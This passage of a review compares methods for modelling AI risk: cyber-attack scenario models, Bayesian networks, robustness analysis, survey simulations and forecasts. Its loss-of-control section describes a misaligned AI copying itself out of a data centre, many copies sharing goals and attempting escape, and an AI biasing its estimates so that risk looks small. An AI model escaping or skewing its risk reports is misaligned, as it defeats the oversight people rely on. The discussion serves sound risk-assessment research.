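In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. The largest proportional increase was in the amateur's invoice fraud, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Estimates were even higher for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In the models, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

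Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each of the four factors contributed to each increase, using logarithms because the factors multiply. In the illustration above, the higher chance of success accounts for 41% of the increase, extra attempts for 35%, new groups for 16% and greater harm for 8%. Across the nine real models, no factor was consistently the most important, but the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first. The simulated experts said that attackers would still lack infrastructure and would risk attracting police attention.

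In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found another cause in the shape of the estimates. For quantities, their formula for the mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 2 but could be anywhere from 1 to 27, with a mean of 6. If a simulated expert says that AI would raise the most likely value to 3, with a range of 2 to 4, the new mean is 3. The modelled mean falls by half, even though the expert predicted a 50% increase in the most likely value, because the new range leaves out the long upper tail.

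Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but think the results can help rank risks. The ranking also warrants caution, because the tail problem could change it by affecting some scenarios more than others.

### Attack and defence in one network

The network approach is instead meant to determine whether an AI system has made the risk intolerable. AI companies already publish thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities, but Jackson and colleagues criticise these thresholds for using vague words such as "meaningful" and for treating risk as all-or-nothing. They propose estimating the probability that a threshold has been crossed. Their sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up, or so abruptly that the whole threat landscape shifts.

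They break this down into measurable variables, using phishing as a case study. Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The attack factors include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well AI can target and personalise them, how much of the operation it can automate, and the volume of attacks. The defence factors include how well filters detect phishing. Arrows connect these to a final factor, whose states could be low, medium, high and intolerable.

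A much smaller network shows how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new AI can write phishing messages as well as a human expert, and a 50% chance that detection is effective. The table gives illustrative probabilities that the risk is intolerable.

| | Weak detection | Effective detection |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes at expert level | 40% | 10% |
| AI does not | 10% | 2% |

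If the two factors are independent, the overall probability is

0.3 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 17.4%.

If tests show that the AI does write at expert level, the probability rises to 25%. If defenders then demonstrate that their detection works, it falls to 10%. A government that had decided to act at 20% would therefore have reason to act after the tests, but not before them or after the demonstration. Officials can also use the network to reason from an outcome back to its likely causes. If they learned only that the risk had become intolerable, they would infer an 80% chance that detection was weak and could investigate that first.

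Real tables are harder to fill. The network paper reports that observed phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the network requires an estimate of how much of that rise AI caused, which the total does not provide. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment closer to what is needed, in which fully automated AI phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about as many as phishing by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The experiment measured only clicks, not whether an attacker could then steal anything. What counts as intolerable also cannot be determined from data, and Jackson and colleagues call it a societal question.

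### Side by side

| | Separate scenarios | One network |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Past rates for each kind of attack, and expert estimates that link them to benchmark scores | Tests of AI systems, incident data and expert estimates for every table |
| Shared causes | The AI's ability, within each scenario | Any cause that the builders include as a factor |
| Coverage | Nine kinds of attack, with no response from defenders | Attack and defence, for as many threats as the builders can support with data |
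| Updating | Look up the result for a new benchmark score, and rebuild the model when criminals change their methods | Enter new evidence and recalculate, and review the arrows from time to time |
| Main decision | Which defences to pay for first | Whether the risk calls for a step such as pausing a release |

The two approaches are similar, because each of the nine scenarios is itself a small Bayesian network. They differ in how much a single network is meant to cover. However, Jackson and colleagues expect the first threshold networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions, so wider coverage is still mostly a goal.

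Separate models are not necessarily simple, either. The phishing network above joins attack to defence, yet it needs only six probabilities and anyone can check it on paper. The ransomware model covers a single kind of attack but requires up to 200 numbers from each expert. Dividing a problem into scenarios narrows the subject of each model but does not limit its number of parameters. A scenario with ten factors and five levels of AI ability lacks the main advantage of a simple model, which is that a critic can see where the answer came from.

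### Causes that the scenarios share

The workshop paper warns that AI abilities tend to rise together. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The scenario models account for this by making every step depend on a benchmark score, but they account less for shared causes on the victim's side. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the probability of each step given success at the previous one, and argue that this is enough because an attack fails if any step fails. That is true if nobody can succeed at a step without having succeeded at all the earlier ones. But their list of tactics doesn't necessarily follow the order of the attack, and an expert who thinks only about the previous step may miss what a long run of successes implies about the victim.

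Suppose half of firms are careless and half are careful, with the same 90% and 10% chances per step as the reckless and careful worlds described earlier. A ten-step attack then succeeds about 17% of the time. An expert who considers only the previous step when estimating each one will put the attack's chance of success at 8%, because they will give every step after the first an 82% chance instead of one that rises towards 90%.

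Shared causes also connect one scenario to another. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion to the nine models, points out that attacks can spread across connected systems, so a model of one system should allow for damage to others. Separate models leave this out, and whether that matters depends on what the user wants to know. If each of nine scenarios has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage in a year, the expected total is $9 billion, however the scenarios are related. But the chance of losing at least $50 billion is below 0.1% if the scenarios are independent, and 10% if a single AI breakthrough would set off all nine together.

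Analysts can estimate expected losses from separate scenarios, and those estimates are enough for many decisions about insurance and budgets. The probability of a catastrophe, however, depends on whether many things can go wrong at once. This is the strongest argument for a network in this case, provided that its builders have some evidence about the causes those failures share.

### Why a set of scenarios gives a lower bound

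The total harm from AI-enabled cyber attacks is the sum over every kind of attack, and nobody can list them all. Including a missing scenario can only increase the total, so an estimate based on nine scenarios tends to be too low. Jackson and colleagues report this as a concern from the workshop, and note that it applies even in cybersecurity, where researchers have unusually good catalogues of threats.

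A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator's limit is $5 billion of expected harm a year. If nine scenarios already add up to $6 billion, the total exceeds the limit regardless of what the missing scenarios would add. If the nine add up to $4 billion, the regulator has learned very little about whether the true figure is below the limit.

Ranking protective measures is less demanding. Suppose one measure would prevent $1.5 billion of the harm in the listed scenarios and another, at the same cost, would prevent $1 billion. The first is better unless the second prevents at least $0.5 billion more of the harm in unlisted scenarios. That could happen if the first stops only one familiar fraud and the second, such as reliable backups, helps against many kinds of attack. An analyst can often judge whether a measure is general enough that unlisted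 scenarios are likely to change the ranking.

The nine models are not a strict lower bound, however, because they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. If an AI company's safeguards stopped half of all attackers from getting any help, the harm that AI adds would be roughly half the model's estimate. Adding up scenarios can also count some losses twice. One of the nine models covers criminals who steal and sell passwords, and it includes the cost of ransomware attacks by the buyers. Adding a separate scenario for ransomware attacks that use bought passwords would count that cost again.

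A network does not automatically give an upper bound, because nobody can reliably allow for attacks they have not thought of. Dung's objection to an "anything else" survival story applies here too.

### What the European Union asks of developers

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies with the most advanced general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls on signatories to both model and estimate these risks. Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" modelling methods but does not define them, and specialists do not agree on what they are. A company could therefore use either a set of scenarios or a network, and an official would have no settled standard for rejecting either.

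AI companies had more basic problems to solve than the choice of method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 16% for identifying risks, which includes risk modelling, and 17% for analysing and evaluating them. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A network's estimate of the chance of crossing a threshold is of little use to a company that has not said what chance it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

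### From misuse to loss of control

Murray and colleagues start from what attackers already do and estimate how much more they could do with AI. This method doesn't work for an attack that has never happened, such as their example of amateur hackers sabotaging a uranium processing plant. The baseline has no attackers and no attempts, and zero multiplied by any effect of AI is still zero, so analysts have to invent the absolute numbers. Catastrophic loss of control over an AI system poses the same problem because there are no past cases from which to take a baseline.

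Some of the method should still apply to loss of control. An AI that tried to copy itself out of a data centre would have to get past many of the same defences as a human thief, so estimates for particular steps of a cyber attack could inform a model of escape. The workshop paper notes that loss of control has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, and a shared list of steps would be useful to build.

The number of attempts is much harder to transfer. Criminal groups make their decisions more or less separately, but copies of one AI system share the same training and probably the same goals. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is misaligned and will try to escape, and a company runs 1,000 copies. The expected number of attempts is ten, whether or not the copies' risks are independent. If they are independent, at least one attempt is almost certain. If the copies all share the same goals, there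 is a 99% chance of no attempt and a 1% chance of a thousand. Multiplying attackers by attempts gives the same result in both cases, but a network can represent the difference by including one factor for the system's goals.

Jackson and colleagues argue that networks suit rare disasters because they can be built without records of past disasters, and cite models of ship collisions and of accidents that spread through chemical plants. But engineers in those fields know how ships steer and how chemicals burn, and they have records of smaller accidents. A network for loss of control would have to rely much more on judgement, including about defences. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were far less developed than other safeguards, and that companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

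Replacing human experts with simulated ones would also be riskier in a model of loss of control than in a model of phishing. The workshop paper calls it circular to use AI models to estimate the risk from AI models, and warns that more capable systems might bias their answers. Such a bias would be one more source of error in a model of phishing, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to make the risk of loss of control look small.

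## Checking models of an event that has not happened

Nobody can test a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can test a model of flood damage, because no such catastrophe has happened and the model is meant to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues add that near misses, which might serve as a substitute, are poorly documented. This difficulty applies equally to a sequence of simple models and to an integrated one.

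Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a limited way to test models of it. Suppose one model gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, another gives 50%, and someone finds them equally credible. If 2070 arrives safely, that person's confidence in the first model should rise only from 50% to 66%, because a safe outcome was quite likely under both. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the models.

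Parts of a model are easier to test than the whole. In an uplift study, for example, researchers measure how much better novice hackers do at a task when they have unrestricted access to an AI system. Modellers can compare the result with their own estimate for that step before adding the estimate to the model. Uplift studies will become harder to run as AI spreads into ordinary work, because fewer people will be working without it to provide a baseline. They also test only single steps, and a model with accurate steps can still connect them wrongly.

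### Varying the numbers

The simplest check on a whole model is to change its inputs and see how much the result changes. If a large change in one input makes little difference, an error in that input matters little. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model that fails these tests should not be the basis for a precise estimate, though even a model that passes both can still be wrong about the world.

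The health economist Alex Bates, who posts on forums as Froolow, tried a thorough version of this check in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's six premises, but they assumed that advanced AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and separated catastrophes caused by an out-of-control AI from those in which people deliberately use AI to destroy humanity.

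Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds. For each one, he picked a respondent's answer at random for the first step, another respondent's answer for the second, and so on, and multiplied the answers together. He took this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people have found no sign of alien civilisations. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while about one in 20 had a risk of 50% or more. The mean was just under 10%, but Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%.

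The lower figure is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting n probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. This gives very low values a lot of weight. If two worlds are equally likely and have risks of 50% and 0.1%, the ordinary mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3%. One reader of the essay objected that the ordinary mean is the right basis for a bet, as it was in Martin and colleagues' simulation. By that measure, the chance of catastrophe is nearly 10% if Bates's simulation is right. Bates accepts that either average is defensible, but mainly argues that people should look at the whole distribution instead.

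Two probability distributions for a risk can have the same average and still support different decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that pausing AI development would remove the risk of catastrophe but do as much harm as a 10% chance of one. If the risk is known to be 16%, pausing is the right choice and further research into the size of the risk is worthless. If the risk is instead equally likely to be 1% or 31%, the average is still 16%, and pausing is still right for anyone who must decide immediately. But if research could reveal the true figure first, people would pause only if it was 31%. Their expected loss would fall from 10 percentage points to 5.5, so the research would be well worth doing.

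Bates therefore recommends spending more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In his simulation, one of the most informative questions was whether a misaligned system could gain enough power to disempower humanity. The self-described experts put the chance that people would fail to contain such a system at about 75%, while the other respondents put it at about 50%.

However, drawing each step separately creates the same independence problem as in Martin and colleagues' simulation. When a reader suggested keeping each person's six answers together, Bates found that the mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%, though missing answers may explain some of the difference. He considered this a tolerable error when the uncertainty covers orders of magnitude. But he was writing for a contest whose sponsor already put the risk at 15% and would have regarded an estimate below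 7% as a major change, whereas a mean of 17% was close to the sponsor's existing estimate.

Bates's method also passed other checks. When he replaced the survey answers with Carlsmith's estimates, varied by at most 1%, he got roughly Carlsmith's original result, so the method does not automatically produce low risks. Reducing the model to four steps made extremely low risks less common but left the geometric mean about the same.

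### Varying the structure

None of those checks could reveal a factor missing from all the versions. In a later essay, Bates argues that people who analyse AI risk spend too much effort on numbers and too little on structure. He picks out one assumption hidden in Carlsmith's structure, that timing doesn't matter. Carlsmith's model multiplies six probabilities, so a catastrophe happens if every step happens, even if people solve the alignment problem first or some other disaster destroys humanity before AI can.

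Bates's alternative is a race between three events. The first is AI getting out of control, which requires steps like Carlsmith's. The second is a solution to alignment, and the third is any unrelated catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a permanent totalitarian government. Whichever happens first determines the outcome. Bates fixes the probability of each step at its average in his survey, so that any change in the result must come from the new structure. He varies only the dates, drawing them at random from the survey answers over thousands of runs.

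The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. About a fifth of the respondents expected the solution to arrive before the catastrophe, but in a model that uses only the medians, it always arrives too late. For example, if a catastrophe were due in 2055 and the solution were equally likely to arrive in 2040, 2060 or 2080, the median date would be five years too late, but the solution would still have a one-in-three chance of arriving in time to save people.

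In Bates's model, the risk from out-of-control AI falls from 9.8% to 6.7%, also by about a third. Delay reduces this risk too, by about half if developers invent advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024. But much of this reduction comes from worlds in which something else destroys humanity first, so the chance of survival does not improve by the same amount.

The size of the effect is open to doubt. When respondents estimated whether alignment would be hard, they may already have considered whether anyone would solve it in time. If so, the race counts the chance of a timely solution twice. Bates also assumes that one discovery ends the danger completely, which he acknowledges is probably unrealistic. He does not claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose, and he lists several ways in which it is worse.

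A different structural change could raise the estimate. Bates cites Nate Soares, who argues that Carlsmith's structure treats catastrophe as an outcome that requires six things to all happen. Soares would make catastrophe the default and ask how many things must go right to avoid it. Varying the structure therefore gives no general reason to expect a higher or lower risk, but it does show that a range obtained only by varying the numbers is too narrow.

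### When several models agree

Another check is to build several models with different assumptions and see whether they give the same result. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins 1966) made the classic case for this. Population biologists had to deal with many species, whose members varied in genes and age, in a changing environment. A "brute force" model of all this might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Nobody could solve the equations, and even a solution would be too complicated to interpret.

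Levins argued that modellers cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. He preferred to give up precision and predict, for example, only whether one quantity would be larger than another. A result could still come from a model's simplifications rather than from the biology, so he proposed treating the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a central biological assumption. If they all led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem.

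One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wider range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct environments, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model that followed a single gene. By contrast, a standard growth equation implies that populations that can grow faster will be smaller on average, and Levins considered this result fragile. It reverses if predators remove a constant proportion of the population. The population then settles at *K*(1 − *p*/*r*), where *K* is the number the environment can support, *p* is the rate of loss to predators and *r* is the growth rate. If *K* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.1, raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the population from 500 to 800.

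In *Robustness Analysis* (2005), the philosopher Michael Weisberg explains the method with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average ratio of predators to prey is *rb*/*m*, where *r* is the prey's growth rate, *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and *m* is the predators' death rate. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so prey become more numerous relative to predators. If *r* is 1, *b* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.5, there is one predator for every five prey. If the pesticide changes *r* to 0.8 and *m* to 0.7, there is one for about every nine.

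This result still holds when modellers limit the number of prey that the environment can support, and again when they limit how much each predator can eat. The original model's endless regular cycles disappear as soon as they add the first limit. Without the extra models, someone might have taken the cycles as seriously as the effect of the pesticide.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. As Weisberg reports their argument, the modeller may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or know neither. Agreement guarantees a true result only in the first case. But modellers look for agreement because all their models are simplified and so, strictly speaking, false. The models may agree because they share a false assumption, and adding another model that shares it won't help.

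Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, insisted that several models make an inference more reliable than one does. According to Weisberg, Levins also denied offering a substitute for observation, which guides the choice of the shared assumption and later tests the predictions. Weisberg himself replies that a robust theorem is a conditional statement that a certain result will follow if a certain causal structure is present and nothing interferes. Comparing models can support this conditional, but people still have to find out whether the structure is present in the world.

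Other philosophers disagree about how much this achieves. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends the method as something close to confirmation. Houkes and Vaesen warn that it may have little or no value for evaluating models, and they stress how much Weisberg's account depends on having a credible family of models to compare. Weisberg's reply seems right, but it is a substantial concession, because it means agreement among the models cannot support the assumption they all share.

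In the sequence of models about war between humans and AI, the bargaining model and the trade model have different payoffs and different remedies, but in both, a sudden rise in the AI's strength makes peace harder to keep. This result is a reasonable candidate for a robust theorem. However, every model in the sequence assumes a goal-directed AI, one that compares possible outcomes and acts to bring about the one it prefers. An AI that only carried out one instruction at a time, with no preference about what happened afterwards, would have no reason to fight for a share of the future.

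Suppose someone is 60% confident that powerful AI systems will be goal-directed and, having no idea whether there will be a conflict if they are not, puts the chance in that case at 50%. Even if the models proved that goal-directed systems lead to conflict, that person should be only 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80% confident that there will be one. Evidence about whether AI systems will be goal-directed could raise this figure, but another model with slightly different payoffs could not.

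It would also help to add models that don't share the war models' assumption of an AI with limitless ambitions, such as Bales's polycrisis and Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse. These have less in common with the models of war than those models have with one another, so agreement between the two groups is more informative. For example, in both groups a society with a weakened ability to respond is in more danger, whether from an attack by an AI or from a series of smaller shocks.

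Levins's later paper also warns people who build integrated models that adding variables can make a model less realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is true and general, but a model that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a model of AI risk might have a single factor for whether safeguards work. If its builders replace that factor with two named safeguards, the model will misrepresent how well protected people are unless it includes all the other important safeguards.

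### Averaging and ranking

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' 2026 workshop were close to a consensus that the field should expect to use many models instead of one. One reason is that different decisions need different models, as with the two approaches to cyber attacks. If a single model is built both to judge whether an AI system has crossed a threshold and to choose between safety measures, it may distort one of the answers.

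The other reason is uncertainty about structure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts could maintain several models with different assumptions and average their results. They cite Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the best predictor, given its past performance. In weather forecasting, this produces well-calibrated probabilities, so events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

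Weather forecasters can calculate how much weight to give each model because they learn every day which models did well. Nobody has that record for AI catastrophe, so the weights would have to come from judgement. Suppose three models give risks of 1%, 5% and 30%. With equal weights, the average is 12%. If the third model gets a weight of only 10% and the other two share the rest equally, the average is 5.7%, roughly half as much. Analysts who publish an average should also publish the separate results, because a gap between 1% and 30% shows that some assumption matters a great deal and is worth investigating.

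Jackson and colleagues think that agreement about what to do may matter more than accuracy about the size of the risk. Their example is two models that give very different estimates of annual damage but put three safety measures in the same order. With illustrative figures:

| | Annual damage | Prevented by measure A | Prevented by measure B | Prevented by measure C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion |
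| Model 2 | $40 billion | $18 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |

The models' estimates of damage differ by a factor of 20, but if the measures cost the same, an official with money for only one should choose A under either model. If A costs $5 billion a year, it is worth buying under the second model but not the first. Orzack and Sober's objection also applies to rankings, since both models might rank A first because neither allows for attackers who learn to get around it.

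Someone also has to collect the models and report on them. Workshop participants saw some appeal in an organisation like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the work of independent modelling groups. But they worried about its record, because its need for consensus exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates. AI companies and governments would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates of AI risk.

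### The record in other fields

The remaining check is how well simple and complex models have performed when their results could be compared with real events. In a 2015 review of forecasting research, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. No paper's evidence showed, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the errors of complex methods were on average 27% larger than those of simple ones.

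This is a good reason to be suspicious of extra parameters, and it fits several workshop participants' doubts about whether detailed models are worthwhile when data are scarce. But the comparisons were possible only because forecasters could see what happened, usually many times. They don't show which kind of model better explains how an unprecedented event might occur. They also don't show that simple models of AI catastrophe are accurate, since a simple method can have smaller errors than a complex one and still be useless.

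Climate economics is closer in subject to AI risk. Integrated assessment models combine the economy and the climate to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called them "close to useless" for analysing policy. He said that modellers chose important inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, and that the equations linking temperature to economic damage had no basis in theory or data. He also argued that we can learn nothing from them about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considered the main reason for concern, and that their apparent precision misleads people.

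Other economists, including John Weyant, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, defended the models in 2017. They accepted that the models had serious weaknesses but thought they were worth improving. Governments need some figure for the damage from carbon when they write regulations, and a formal model at least lets critics see where the figure came from. Pindyck could criticise the damage equations because the modellers had published them.

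Both sides' arguments apply to AI. Pindyck's criticism applies more strongly to AI than to climate, because climate modellers can rely on well-tested physics for part of their work, while AI modellers have nothing comparable for the behaviour of superhuman AI. But he is criticising invented inputs, so his criticism applies equally to a simple model that contains an invented probability. It is a reason to prefer simple models only where they need fewer invented inputs or make them easier to notice.

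Nuclear power's record is the best available test of estimates for rare disasters. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about one in 20,000 per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in 1979.

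By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about 0.7 core melts. Three major accidents had involved core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the last destroyed three reactor cores. If the estimate were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more separate accidents would be only about 3%. However, the study examined two American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. The United States alone had one core melt in fewer than 4,000 reactor-years. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least one in that time would be about one in six. Even after decades of operation, the American record does not confirm or refute the estimate.

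The study was better at identifying the main sources of risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. This matched the later accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The model's structure was therefore useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the cooling of several reactors, which illustrates the danger of treating failures with a shared cause as independent.

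These lessons transfer only partly to AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can largely specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but AI developers cannot do the same for general-purpose systems. AI developers could more directly copy the practice of recording near misses. Since 1979, American regulators have studied reactor incidents to estimate how close each came to damaging the core, so they can learn about disasters from events that happen much more often.

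The most recent dispute over complexity is about when AI will reach certain abilities. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario based partly on forecasts of the length of tasks AI systems will be able to complete. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling in task length would take 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that such a curve reaches an infinite length by a fixed date, regardless of where it starts.

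Suppose AI systems can complete tasks that take a person one hour, the milestone is tasks of 10,000 hours, and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the milestone is 53 months away. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 30 months away. Starting from one-minute tasks instead delays the milestone by 24 months in the first case but by less than five in the second. Someone who varied only the starting point in the second case might conclude that the forecast was robust, even though it depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

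The AI Futures Project later replaced this forecast with a more detailed model and postponed its date for fully automated coding by a few years. In 2026 Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, published a simplified version with 8 parameters instead of 33, because he thought the detailed model was hard to understand and too sensitive to some of its assumptions. His median forecast was that AI would do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. The simpler model leaves out some of the developments that make the detailed one predict very rapid progress, so its result suggests that rapid automation does not depend on them. But Kwa derived it from the detailed model, and both assume that computing power for AI will keep growing, so their agreement is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

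Models of AI timelines are easier to check than models of catastrophe because the dates they forecast will soon arrive. If AI systems are still far from automating AI research in 2033, Kwa's median forecast will have been too early, and modellers will be able to look for the assumption that caused the error. Some of these forecasts are inputs to models of catastrophe, so correcting them will correct that part of those models too. The later steps in those models, such as whether people could contain a misaligned system, will remain untested.
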